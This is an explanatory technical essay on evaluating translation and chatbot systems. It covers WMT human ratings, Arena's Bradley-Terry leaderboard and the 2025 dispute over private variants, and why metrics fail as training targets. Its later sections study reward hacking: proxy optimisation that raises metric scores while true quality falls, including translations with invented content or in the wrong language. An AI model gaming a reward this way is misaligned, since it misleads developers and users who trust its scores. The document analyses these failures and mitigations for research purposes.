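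For 2026, WMT planned to have people rate all submitted systems, apart from obviously broken ones, and to publish no preliminary ranking by metrics. Annotators would see three translations of the same text together and annotate each in the same way as before, so that they compare and rate in one step. To make this affordable, WMT planned to choose what to rate next based on the scores so far. Pearmut, the annotation tool it adopted, can send most new ratings to the leading systems and spread the rest at random. This finds the best system sooner, but it leaves rough estimates for the others, and a good system with unluckily low early ratings may stay underrated for a long time.

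### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has collected votes from the public since 2023. A user types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous chatbots, and votes for one or declares a tie. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena fits the Bradley-Terry model to these votes, with one strength for each chatbot rather than one score for each output. Ranking chatbots by their share of wins would be unfair, because a chatbot that meets weak opponents wins more often.

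If voters prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1 in each case. The model multiplies these odds and predicts that A would beat C at odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time, even if no one has compared A and C directly. Arena scales its published scores so that a difference of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1. On that scale, a 35-point lead corresponds to a win rate of 55%.

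The ranking is reliable only if the statistical model's assumptions hold. The votes must be a fair sample of each system's performance, preferences must be transitive (if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C), and a chain of matches must connect every system to every other. Singh and colleagues argue that Arena's way of retiring models undermined these assumptions. They found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in matches, although Arena listed only 47 as retired.

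### How many judgements a decision takes

Suppose people would prefer system X to system Y in 55% of all comparisons. In a sample of $n$ independent comparisons, X's share of wins varies by chance, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the true win rate. At the usual 5% significance level, X's share has to be at least 1.96 standard deviations above 50% before an evaluator can call the systems different. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference, this threshold has to lie 0.84 standard deviations below 55%:

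$$0.5 + 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n}} = 0.55 - 0.84\sqrt{\frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{n}}$$

Solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84 \times 0.497}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 780$$

The number of comparisons needed to detect that raters prefer one system grows with the inverse square of its win rate's margin over 50%. A 60% win rate takes about 190 comparisons to detect, while a 52% win rate takes about 4,900.

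Real votes are less informative than this calculation assumes. If a quarter of them are ties and the evaluator discards those, 780 useful votes require 1,040 in total. If a fifth of the voters choose at random, a true win rate of 55% looks like 54%, and the number of useful votes needed rises from 780 to about 1,220. More votes on the same prompt also add less information than votes on new prompts, because X tends to win most of the votes on a prompt that suits it. With $m$ votes per prompt and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the number needed grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. For five votes per prompt and a correlation of 0.2, this raises the original 780 to about 1,400.

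To detect a difference between two systems' ratings, an evaluator needs about $7.85\,(s/\delta)^2$ passages, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the systems' score difference on a passage and $\delta$ is the average difference to detect. Detecting a gap of 2 points when $s$ is 20 takes about 785 passages. Both systems should translate the same passages, so that easy and hard texts affect them equally. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, estimated that using different passages for each system would have increased the variance by 16% to 181% across six WMT datasets.

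In WMT's 2025 evaluation of English-to-Japanese translation, annotators spent more than nine hours on each system, making 378 ratings at an average of 89 seconds each. The correlation between annotators on the shared passages was only 0.28, compared with 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic, where annotators spent less than half as long on each rating. Kocmi and colleagues found that neither speed nor the number of marked errors predicted how well annotators agreed.

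### Combining a few ratings with many metric scores

Metric scores are cheap but biased, while human ratings are trustworthy but scarce. Prediction-powered evaluation uses both. A metric scores every output, people rate a random sample, and the sample shows how far to correct the metric. For each passage, let $h$ be the human score of X minus that of Y, and let $m$ be the same difference in metric scores. With bars for averages, the estimate of X's true lead is

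$$\hat\delta = \bar h_{\text{rated}} - \lambda\left(\bar m_{\text{rated}} - \bar m_{\text{unrated}}\right)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much weight the metric gets. Suppose people rate 100 passages and put X ahead by 2 points. The metric puts X ahead by 6 points on those passages and by 5 points on 900 others. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is $2 - (6 - 5) = 1$. The metric exaggerates X's lead, but the exaggeration is in both metric averages and cancels out. What remains is the information that the rated passages happened to suit X slightly better than the rest.

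For any fixed $\lambda$, the estimate is correct on average, however biased the metric is, provided the sample is random. Choosing the passages where the systems' translations differ most, as WMT's 2025 evaluation did, would not meet this condition for estimating quality on the whole test set.

The best $\lambda$ depends on how closely the two differences move together:

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\text{Cov}(h, m)}{(1 + L/U)\,\text{Var}(m)}$$

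Here $L$ is the number of rated passages and $U$ the number of unrated ones. With this value, the variance of the estimate is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\delta) = \frac{\text{Var}(h)}{L}\left(1 - \frac{U}{L+U}\,\rho^2\right)$$

where $\rho$ is now the correlation between $h$ and $m$ across passages. The factor in front is the variance from human ratings alone. When there are many more unrated passages than rated ones, the method therefore saves a share of about $\rho^2$ of the ratings. A correlation of 0.3 saves 9%, and it takes a correlation of about 0.7 to save half. A metric with no correlation saves nothing.

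To save annotation, a metric has to predict on which passages X beats Y by more than usual. It is not enough to rank systems well. On WMT's 2023 data from Japanese into English, BLEU's average scores for systems had a correlation of 0.94 with people's, but it would have saved only 1.6% of the ratings. Gao and colleagues calculated the average saving over all pairs of systems for 25 to 35 metrics on each dataset:

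| Dataset | Best metric | Saving | Saving with BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, English to German | MetricX | 15.5% | 1.3% |
| 2022, English to Russian | MetricX | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| 2022, Chinese to English | COMET-22 | 9.3% | 0.5% |
| 2023, English to Chinese | CometKiwi | 18.6% | 0.3% |
| 2023, Japanese to English | CometKiwi-XXL | 10.1% | 1.6% |
| 2024, Czech to Ukrainian | MetricX-24 | 12.4% | 4.3% |

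No metric was best on every dataset, but a version of COMET was among the top five on all six. In the earlier example with 785 passages, even the best metrics would have reduced the number that people had to rate by only about 70 to 150.

The advantage over using a metric alone is much larger. Gao and colleagues repeatedly drew samples from the WMT data and computed 95% confidence intervals for the difference between systems. When they used only scores from GEMBA, a prompted language model, the intervals contained the true difference about 30% of the time. Adding human ratings brought this close to 95% and made the intervals narrower than those from human ratings alone. With few rated passages, however, the standard significance test could report false differences too often. For such cases, Gao and colleagues recommend a permutation test, which randomly flips the signs of the differences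 to see how large a gap chance alone would produce.

### Private variants and the 2025 dispute over Arena

A leaderboard score depends partly on chance. If a developer privately enters several variants of a model and publishes only the highest score, that score will tend to be too high. For example, if 10 variants are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average. With 50 variants, it will be about 22 points too high.

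Singh and colleagues accused Arena of allowing this. Shortly before Meta released Llama 4 in 2025, they found 27 private variants from Meta on the platform, 10 from Google and none from academic labs. Several of the critics disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. They entered the same Cohere model twice under different names, and the copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. They also simulated the benefit of private testing, but their paper reports it inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

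Arena replied that the simulated gain depended on a spread between variants that the critics had picked arbitrarily. It estimated that choosing the best of 50 variants adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the effect disappears as new votes on the released model come in. It also pointed out that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlapped, so chance could explain the difference between their scores. Arena denied favouring large companies, saying that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could enter as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025.

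Arena's estimate of the luck involved is plausible. With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, chance moves a score by about 6 points, so the luckiest of 50 equal variants would score about 14 points too high. But the overlap between the two copies doesn't refute the critics, because a developer who publishes the best of several scores is exploiting chance differences. Larger gains would have to come from variants that voters actually prefer. Arena considers selecting such variants a benefit because it helps developers find their best models, but that depends on whether voters' preferences match what other users need.

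Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, objected that Arena's first public reply did not address the incentive to enter dozens of models and hide all but the best result. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score and limit the number of private variants, suggesting three at a time as an example. Arena instead promised to state that all developers may test several variants, and to mark retired models. If a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, Arena would also label the released model's score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. The new votes would correct for most of the luck in picking the highest-scoring variant, but the other variants' scores would stay hidden.

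The two sides also disagreed about data. Singh and colleagues trained a model on varying amounts of Arena data and found that its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts from Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that this is weak evidence about the real leaderboard because a language model, rather than people, judges ArenaHard. Arena also disputed a figure of 8.8% for the share of open models and put the share at 40.9%. The difference is mostly a matter of definition, since the critics' paper attributes 8.9% of the data to fully open-source models and another 29.7% to models with only open weights.

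### Style and length

Collecting more votes reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't correct for voters who reward something other than quality. Suppose two chatbots are equally good, but one writes longer answers, and length adds 0.4 to its strength in the Bradley-Terry model. The chatbot with longer answers will win about 60% of the votes and lead by about 70 Elo points, however many people vote.

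Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Arena in April 2025, which puzzled users who didn't find it that good. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a news report, says Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that was not the one available to users. Surge AI, a company that sells human annotation, reports that this version answered a question about the time with bullet points, bold text and emojis. Surge AI also checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them, which it attributes to voters preferring impressive answers to correct ones. This figure is not an error rate, because Surge AI has a commercial interest in the conclusion and even careful judges often disagree about answers.

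A partial remedy is to add differences in length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry model and rank chatbots by their estimated strength after accounting for those differences. Arena has offered such a ranking, which it calls style control, since 2024. However, the adjustment doesn't distinguish padding from useful detail, so it may also penalize a chatbot whose answers are longer because they are more complete.

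Professional annotators have preferences and blind spots too. In WMT's 2025 evaluation, human translations reached the top group in only six of 15 language pairs. Kocmi and colleagues say this may partly reflect the annotators' taste in style and vocabulary. Literary texts received the highest scores of any domain, possibly because annotators looking for errors give high marks to an error-free translation, even if it loses the author's voice.

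## Why a metric that correlates with people can fail as a training target

Human ratings cost too much to collect after every training step, so developers often train or select on an automatic metric instead. Shy-hunyuan-MT, first on metrics but far behind with people in Egyptian Arabic, shows how badly this can go. A good record of agreement with people doesn't protect a metric from such failures, for a reason that has three premises:

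1. Researchers measure a metric's agreement with people on outputs that existing systems have produced.
2. Training or selecting on the metric shifts the outputs towards whatever the metric scores highest, which may include kinds of output that were rare or absent in the test.
3. Rare outputs have little effect on a correlation and absent ones have none, so a high correlation is compatible with large errors on them.

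A high correlation with human judgements doesn't guarantee that people will like the outputs an engineer gets by maximising the metric, but they may. If the metric's errors are random, high-scoring outputs are still better on average, though by less than their scores suggest. The risk is that the metric makes large errors on the outputs it scores highest.

### A hundred outputs and one wrong score

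Suppose a model can produce a hundred translations of a sentence, all equally likely, with true quality 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. A metric scores every translation at its true quality except the worst, which it scores 100.

The true scores run from 0 to 99 and the metric's from 1 to 100, so both have a variance of 833.25. Their covariance is 783.75, so the Pearson correlation is 783.75 / 833.25 ≈ 0.94. The metric also orders 98% of pairs correctly, because it misorders only the 99 of 4,950 pairs that include the worst translation. No real metric comes close to this level of agreement on single translations, but an engineer who picks the translation this metric scores highest still gets the worst one.

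In practice, the engineer would sample $n$ candidates and keep the one with the highest score. If the samples are independent, the chance that the worst translation is among them is $1 - 0.99^n$.

| Candidates sampled | Chance of picking the worst | Average metric score of the pick | Average true quality of the pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50.5 | 49.5 |
| 10 | 10% | 91.4 | 81.8 |
| 50 | 39% | 98.5 | 59.0 |
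| 100 | 63% | 99.4 | 36.0 |
| 200 | 87% | 99.8 | 13.2 |

This flawed metric is very useful for choosing among about ten candidates. With more candidates, its score keeps rising while true quality falls, and by 100 the chosen translation is worse than one picked at random. An engineer who watched only the score would not notice the decline, and a test on 50 random outputs would miss the flaw about 60% of the time.

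### What a correlation can guarantee

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a formal version of this problem. Their theory covers reinforcement learning in general, but it takes a simpler form when a model writes one output for one input. Let $\pi_0$ be the starting model, $R$ the true quality of an output and $\tilde R$ the proxy. The proxy is *r-correlated* if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[\frac{\tilde R - \tilde\mu}{\tilde\sigma} \cdot \frac{R - \mu}{\sigma}\right] = r > 0$$

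where the means $\tilde\mu$ and $\mu$ and the standard deviations $\tilde\sigma$ and $\sigma$ are those of the starting model's own outputs. This is the ordinary Pearson correlation, with the population of outputs made explicit. The definition allows the proxy to be wildly wrong about anything the starting model rarely writes.

*Reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has lower average true quality than the starting model. A proxy is *hackable* if reward hacking occurs with some policy that maximises it. The metric in the example is hackable, because maximising it lowers average quality from 49.5 to 0. One of the paper's examples is a traffic simulation in which average speed is the proxy for short journeys. The trained cars block the motorway's on-ramps, so motorway traffic flows freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

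Under this definition, quality can fall well below its peak before it counts as hacking. With 50 candidates, the pick in the example has already fallen that far, but its average of 59 doesn't count as hacking because it is still above 49.5.

Laidlaw and colleagues then derive a limit on the damage. Let $\tilde g$ be the policy's gain over the starting model on the proxy, in standard deviations of the proxy, and $g$ its gain in true quality, in standard deviations of true quality. Then

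$$g \geq \frac{1}{r}\left(\tilde g - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right), \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - 1\right]$$

The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. It is 0 if nothing has changed, and it grows quickly when the policy concentrates on outputs that the starting model rarely wrote. The bound holds only if the policy never produces an output to which the starting model gave zero probability.

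The bound suggests a remedy, which is to maximise the average proxy score minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$ instead of the proxy score alone. Here $\lambda = \tilde\sigma\sqrt{1 - r^2}$, so the penalty is stronger when the correlation is weaker. Developers of language models already penalise movement away from the starting model, but they usually measure it with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio $\pi(y)/\pi_0(y)$. In the example, moving from a random choice among the metric's top 50 outputs to its single top output raises the KL divergence from 0.7 to 4.6, and $\chi^2$ from 1 to 99. The chi-squared penalty is therefore much harsher than the KL penalty on a policy that always produces one rare output.

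In their language-model experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model as the "true" quality and a smaller one as the proxy. The starting model scored 16.37 on the large reward model. Training on the proxy without a penalty lowered this to 9.16, while training with the KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and with the chi-squared penalty to 16.94. Either penalty clearly prevented the collapse, but the evidence for preferring chi-squared is weak, because the difference of 0.13 is smaller than the KL result's standard deviation of 0.27 over five runs. The large reward model is also only a proxy. The researchers didn't train on it directly because they found that a policy could hack it too, given enough optimisation.

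Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same definition but treat the true reward as unknown. Any reward function with correlation $r$ to the proxy might be the true one, so they train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. They solve for this worst case exactly, which gives a tighter bound:

$$g \geq r\,\tilde g - \sqrt{1 - r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \tilde g^2}$$

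The first term is the gain to expect if true quality rises in a straight line with the proxy. The second is the most that errors could take away. Both bounds can be checked on the example by letting the model choose at random among the metric's top few outputs:

| Outputs kept | $\chi^2$ | Metric gain | Guaranteed by Laidlaw and colleagues | Guaranteed by Liu and colleagues | Actual gain in quality |
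|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50 | 1 | 25 | 16.2 | 18.6 | 24 |
| Top 10 | 9 | 45 | 16.6 | 17.2 | 36 |
| Top 4 | 24 | 48 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| Top 1 | 99 | 49.5 | −51.1 | −49.5 | −49.5 |

In the last row, the actual loss equals the newer bound, so no other true reward with a correlation of 0.94 could have made that choice worse. Some algebra shows that both bounds are positive under the same condition, $\tilde g > \sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. The follow-up therefore guarantees an improvement in the same cases as the original, but the guaranteed improvement is larger, and the follow-up gives a different objective to train on.

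Liu and colleagues tested their policies on five tasks, including one with language models. The policies did better than the earlier method in the worst case, which is unsurprising because they were trained for it, and stayed competitive on true reward. In practice, nobody knows $r$ when the true reward is hidden. The researchers tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result, and they say there is no principled way to choose. They also point out that the earlier study tuned its penalty by looking at the true reward, which a developer can't do.

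This condition is hard to meet in translation. Suppose metric scores are normally distributed and an engineer keeps the best of $n$ candidates. Then $\chi^2 = (n-1)^2/(2n-1)$, and the theory guarantees an improvement only if the correlation exceeds about 0.62 for 8 candidates, 0.95 for 128 and 0.99 for 1,000. Metrics don't reach even 0.95 on single translations, so only experiments with human judges can settle whether selecting among many translations helps.

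### Choosing among candidate translations

Translation systems traditionally output something close to the translation that the model considers most probable. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, while beam search keeps several partial translations and extends the best of them. *Minimum Bayes risk* (MBR) decoding instead samples many candidates and picks the one that is most like the others according to a metric. The other candidates take the place of the reference text that the metric, $u$, would normally use:

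$$\hat y = \arg\max_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{y \in \mathcal{H}} u(h, y)$$

If the candidates are "He has left", "He left" and "She ate", the first two score higher than the third because they are similar to each other. The method assumes that the model's samples resemble what human translators would write. It also takes a lot of computation, since 1,000 candidates require a million comparisons.

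Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, tested MBR on news with 1,000 candidates per sentence. One of their metrics was BLEURT, a neural network trained on human ratings. Professional translators marked errors in the English-to-German output under MQM, where lower scores are better:

| Method | BLEU | BLEURT | MQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 34.3 | 71.6 | 2.03 |
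| MBR with BLEU | 34.7 | 70.5 | 1.86 |
| MBR with YiSi-1 | 34.2 | 71.6 | 2.45 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 25.4 | 79.0 | 1.66 |
| Human translator | 31.5 | 75.6 | 0.39 |

MBR with BLEURT was significantly better than beam search, although it lost almost nine points of BLEU. It also scored better from German into English, but not significantly. BLEURT still overrated the translations selected with it. Their BLEURT score was 79.0, compared with 75.6 for the human translation, but the translators found about four times as much wrong with them.

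In one of the same study's two failures, the researchers selected from the same candidates with quality estimation instead of MBR. On a scale from 0 to 6, translators gave beam search 4.47 and MBR with BLEURT 4.67, but gave the translations selected by two versions of COMET-QE only 4.05 and 3.44. Some of these translations had nothing to do with the source sentence. With quality estimation, a single scoring error can be enough to select an absurd candidate, whereas MBR compares each candidate with all the others, so an absurd one usually scores low.

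The other failure occurred with the same metric but a weaker translation model, which had 93 million parameters instead of 375 million and produced worse candidates. MBR with BLEURT lowered the human rating from 4.31 to 3.55, while the BLEURT score rose slightly, from 69.7 to 70.5.

*Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) confirmed the problem with quality estimation on four datasets. Selecting translations by COMET-QE raised the COMET score on all four, but people rated the results lower each time. On a five-point scale, the drop was only 0.01 on one dataset, while the largest, for English into Russian, was from 3.62 to 3.25. For that language pair, annotators who marked individual errors found 80 critical ones, compared with 49 for beam search. The paper also tested a weighted combination of four quality estimation metrics and the model's own probability, with weights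 tuned to maximise COMET on separate data. People rated this above beam search on all four datasets, and the difference was significant on two.

By 2024, translation models had improved and the results were different. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, sampled 128 translations per sentence from Gemini 1.0 Pro. Raters marked errors in translations of 400 segments for each of six language pairs, with one rater judging all versions of a given segment. MBR or quality estimation with a single metric generally did no better than greedy decoding. It did significantly worse in four cases, including MetricX from Chinese into English.

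Averaged over all language pairs in the study, MBR with MetricX improved the scores from every version of xCOMET and CometKiwi, so checking MetricX's choices with a different neural metric would have given false reassurance. Scores from word-matching metrics fell sharply, with BLEU dropping from 26.4 to 18.1, but that wasn't a reliable warning either, since BLEU had also fallen in 2021 when people saw an improvement.

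In one of the errors, a customer in a Chinese text asks whether an order has shipped, and the seller replies "not yet" but says it can go out in the afternoon. Selecting with either MetricX or xCOMET produced a translation in which the seller says they "don't have it in stock yet". It reads well, and both metrics scored it above the greedy translation, but the rater gave it 10 penalty points for accuracy errors. Kovacs and colleagues found that selecting with one metric tended to make translations more fluent in well-resourced languages and less accurate in most languages. They suspect that earlier gains came largely from fluency, which newer models already have. They also considered whether unfamiliar kinds of text had misled the metrics, but found no clear pattern across news, reviews, speech and social media.

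Combining metrics worked better. The best method ranked all 128 candidates separately under each of several metrics and chose the one with the best average rank. Raters found it significantly better than greedy decoding overall, and it came first in five of the six language pairs. The hundred-output example suggests why. If a second metric scores every output correctly, the worst output ranks first under one metric and last under the other, for an average of 50.5. The best output ranks second and first, for an average of 1.5, so it is chosen. Averaging doesn't help if both metrics make the same mistake, which is a real risk when they are trained on the same WMT ratings.

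### When related metrics select and evaluate

*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) defines *metric interference* as the use of the same or related metrics for both development and evaluation. To study it, the paper compares two ways of improving a 7-billion-parameter translation model. One replaces the model with a 70-billion-parameter version, which involves no metric. The other keeps the small model and uses MBR with COMET to choose among 20 candidates.

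For the larger model, COMET and chrF agreed on whether the English-to-Chinese translation had improved or worsened in more than 70% of sentences. For MBR, about a third of the sentences improved on COMET but got worse on chrF. Even where chrF didn't change, COMET rose by almost two points on average. Normally, a two-point difference between systems would mean that people almost certainly prefer the higher-scoring one. MBR with BLEURT also inflated COMET scores, though less, which is further evidence that a related metric isn't an independent check.

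A disagreement with chrF alone could come from flaws in chrF, so Pombal and colleagues repeated the comparison with human ratings from WMT's 2024 evaluation and found a similar distortion. In that evaluation, a system that used MBR with COMET ranked first in all 11 language pairs on automatic metrics, but not on human ratings. The next year, WMT's organisers warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that a ranking by metrics may favour systems that select their outputs with quality estimation or MBR.

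Interference was milder when a metric was used only to select the training data. Pombal and colleagues trained small models on 80,000 examples, either drawn at random from 10 million or selected using one of three metrics. Each metric favoured the model trained on the examples it had selected, but most of the other metrics also scored that model above the one trained on random examples. The improvement was therefore probably real, though the scores couldn't show which metric had selected the best examples.

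MintAdjust, a proposed correction, learns to predict COMET's score from the scores of other metrics, using translations that no metric had influenced. The prediction then replaces the inflated score. In comparisons between the MBR system and its strongest competitors, this raised agreement with people from 0.678 to 0.685, but over all competitors it made almost no difference. Versions built on other sets of metrics did better, reaching 0.866 over all competitors, compared with COMET's 0.828. The method makes evaluation fairer without improving the selected translations.

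### Training on a quality estimation score

Selecting among candidates leaves the model unchanged, but training on a metric changes it, and each round starts from the results of the last one. In *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) used quality estimation as the reward. The model generated eight translations of each source sentence, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the one the metric scored highest. They repeated this for 10 or 20 rounds.

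A flaw can spread quickly this way. In the hundred-output example, if the model learns to reproduce each round's picks exactly, the worst output's share rises from 1% to 8% after one round of choosing the best of eight, to 47% after two, and to over 99% after three. Three rounds are equivalent to choosing the best of 512 outputs from the original model.

He et al. saw a similar but less extreme problem. For a Chinese heading about the rule of drinking Red Label whisky, the metric scored a correct English translation at 2.84, a version that added five invented rules for responsible drinking at 5.60, and a German translation at 4.58. Such outputs were uncommon at first but could multiply late in training. In three of four settings with this metric, the reward kept rising while BLEURT scores eventually fell. In the worst case, BLEURT dropped from 59.4 to 41.4, but COMET rose from 71.2 to 73.6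 even though many of the outputs were in the wrong language.

The researchers fixed this with a simple program that checked each candidate's language and its length relative to the source, and excluded any candidate that failed. Where the loss had been worst, this turned it into a gain, with BLEURT rising from 59.4 to 65.9. Professional translators also compared the resulting model with the one before feedback training. They judged the new model's translations better or equally good in 92.5% of cases from English into Chinese and 87.3% from Chinese into English.

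These percentages include ties, so they overstate how often the training helped. The translators never judged the model trained without the checks, and the evidence that it got worse comes from BLEURT and the researchers' own inspection. That evidence is probably enough when the output is in the wrong language. He et al. acknowledge that their checks can't catch a fluent translation of the right length that says something false. The metrics in the 2024 MBR study favored this kind of error.

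### What separates the successes from the failures

The number of candidates doesn't explain the pattern. MBR succeeded with 1,000 candidates in 2021 and often failed with 128 in 2024, while training on the best of just eight could ruin a model. These studies used different models, metrics and languages, and no experiment has varied one factor at a time across all of them, but some conditions recur.

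The candidate translations must be good enough that the metric rarely has to score absurd ones. This would explain why the same metric helped a strong model and harmed a weak one in 2021. It also helps if something other than the metric's score can reject an absurd candidate. In MBR this is the comparison with the other candidates, and in He and colleagues' training it was the check on language and length. Developers can also train the metric to recognise very bad translations. The newer BLEURT's training data included random sentence pairs for this purpose.

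A metric can also help only if the translations still have room to improve in ways it can detect. In 2021, beam search was far behind human translators, and a metric that gave higher scores to natural wording could correct many of its faults. In the 2024 study, greedy decoding already scored better than the human reference translations in all six language pairs. The metrics' own errors then mattered more, because the candidates differed mainly in details of meaning that the metrics measure poorly. Among the translations that people rated in that study, MetricX's scores, computed as in MBR, had a Kendall correlation with the human scores of only 0.09 to 0.29. If this explanation is right, a metric that helps today's model may not help a better one.

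### Whether human judgements avoid the problem

If people judge every candidate and the engineer picks the one they like best, no metric errors can affect the choice. But training on human judgements usually means collecting them once and then changing the model. The first two premises apply here as well, since people judged the old model's outputs and training produces new ones. In the hundred-output example, if nobody judged the worst output, the judgements contain no information about it, whether the engineer fits a reward model to them or trains the policy directly. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that methods such as DPO may resist metric bias better because they don't use the evaluation metric, but add that similar problems could still occur, partly because the training data are so similar.

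Asking people about the new outputs addresses this more directly. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) optimise a policy for a proxy reward, then collect comparisons between its behaviour and that of a reference policy. They use the comparisons to learn a correction, add it to the proxy and optimise again. They try to leave the proxy unchanged where it already agrees with the comparisons. Where it doesn't, they favour lowering the score of the rejected behaviour over raising that of the preferred one, because they assume that most harmful errors are scores that are too high.

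This makes good use of a small number of judgements. In the hundred-output example, a random pair includes the worst output only 2% of the time, but the metric's favourite is the worst output, so every comparison with the favourite includes it. On simulated control tasks, including the traffic task, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' method needed far fewer comparisons than methods that learned a reward from scratch.

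The method was not tested on text, and its comparisons came from a simulation that applied the Bradley-Terry model to the true reward. The simulated judges therefore made random mistakes but had no consistent biases. If human judges favoured long answers, the correction would learn to favour them too.

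## Reward models for summarisation and instruction following

If developers can't rely on an existing metric as a training target, they can fit a reward model to people's judgements of the kind of output the policy produces. The reward model is still a proxy for human judgement, so they usually combine it with a penalty that keeps the policy close to the starting model.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

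Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied this procedure to posts from the website Reddit, using posts whose authors had added a short summary of their own. The starting model was a language model in the style of GPT-3 that the researchers had fine-tuned on these summaries. From there they took three steps, which a developer can repeat with the improved policy:

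1. Sample summaries of each post from the current policy, the starting model and other sources, including the author's own summary, and ask people which of two is better.
2. Fit a reward model to these comparisons.
3. Train the policy to write summaries that the reward model scores highly.

The reward model starts out as the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, $r$. Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over all comparisons. For a post $x$, let $y_w$ be the summary that the person chose and $y_l$ the one they rejected. The loss for this comparison is

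$$\log\left(1 + e^{r(x, y_l) - r(x, y_w)}\right)$$

which is the earlier formula with the logistic function written out. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so the researchers then shifted all scores to give the authors' own summaries an average of 0.

In the third step, the policy doesn't simply maximise $r$. Its reward is

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

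where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_0$ the starting model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own outputs, the logarithm is the KL divergence from the starting model. Suppose a summary scores 2 and training has raised its probability from 1% to 20%. With $\beta = 0.5$, the penalty is $0.5 \times \log 20 \approx 1.5$, which leaves a reward of 0.5. Another summary that scores only 1, but is as probable as it was at the start, now earns more, so training moves probability back towards it.

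Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to stop the policy from collapsing onto one way of writing and to keep its outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on.

The training algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. The policy writes a whole summary and the reward model scores it, while another network, the value function, predicts the score. PPO makes the summary's tokens more probable if the score is higher than predicted, and less probable otherwise. It also limits how much one update can change the policy.

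### A reward fitted to 2,500 ratings

Training on a fitted reward predates this pipeline. Kreutzer and colleagues had tried it with judgements of just 800 translations, and *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) applied it to news summaries. The paper used an existing set of 500 articles, each with four summaries from automatic systems and one reference summary. Five crowd workers had rated every summary from −1 to 1.

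The researchers first checked whether ROUGE, then the usual reward for training summarisers, could identify good summaries. They counted a summary as good if its average rating was at least 0.5 and it was among the best two for its article. Only 41% of the summaries that ROUGE-2 identified as good met this definition. ROUGE-2's rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.26, and BLEU and several newer metrics did little better.

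They then fitted their own scorer in two ways, by regression on the ratings and by turning the ratings into comparisons, with up to ten pairs per article. Its input was the article and the summary, without a reference text. The best version used BERT, an existing language model, to turn the texts into vectors. Because they had so little data, they left BERT unchanged and trained only a small network on top of it. Trained on comparisons, this scorer reached a rank correlation of 0.51, and 56% of its picks were good, compared with 0.49 and 54% when trained on ratings.

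Böhm and colleagues tested the scorer as a reward on a summariser that selects sentences from the article and then rewrites them. They trained the selecting part twice, once with ROUGE as the reward and once with the learned scorer. Three people then rated both versions' summaries of 20 articles.

| Reward used in training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Average human rating | Higher rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
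| ROUGE | 40.9 | 17.8 | 38.5 | 1.75 | 15% of articles |
| Learned from ratings | 39.2 | 17.4 | 37.5 | 2.20 | 75% of articles |

The difference in human ratings was statistically significant, although 20 articles is a small sample. An evaluator who relied on ROUGE would have chosen the wrong system. The version trained on ROUGE also repeated sentences in six summaries, compared with two for the other version.

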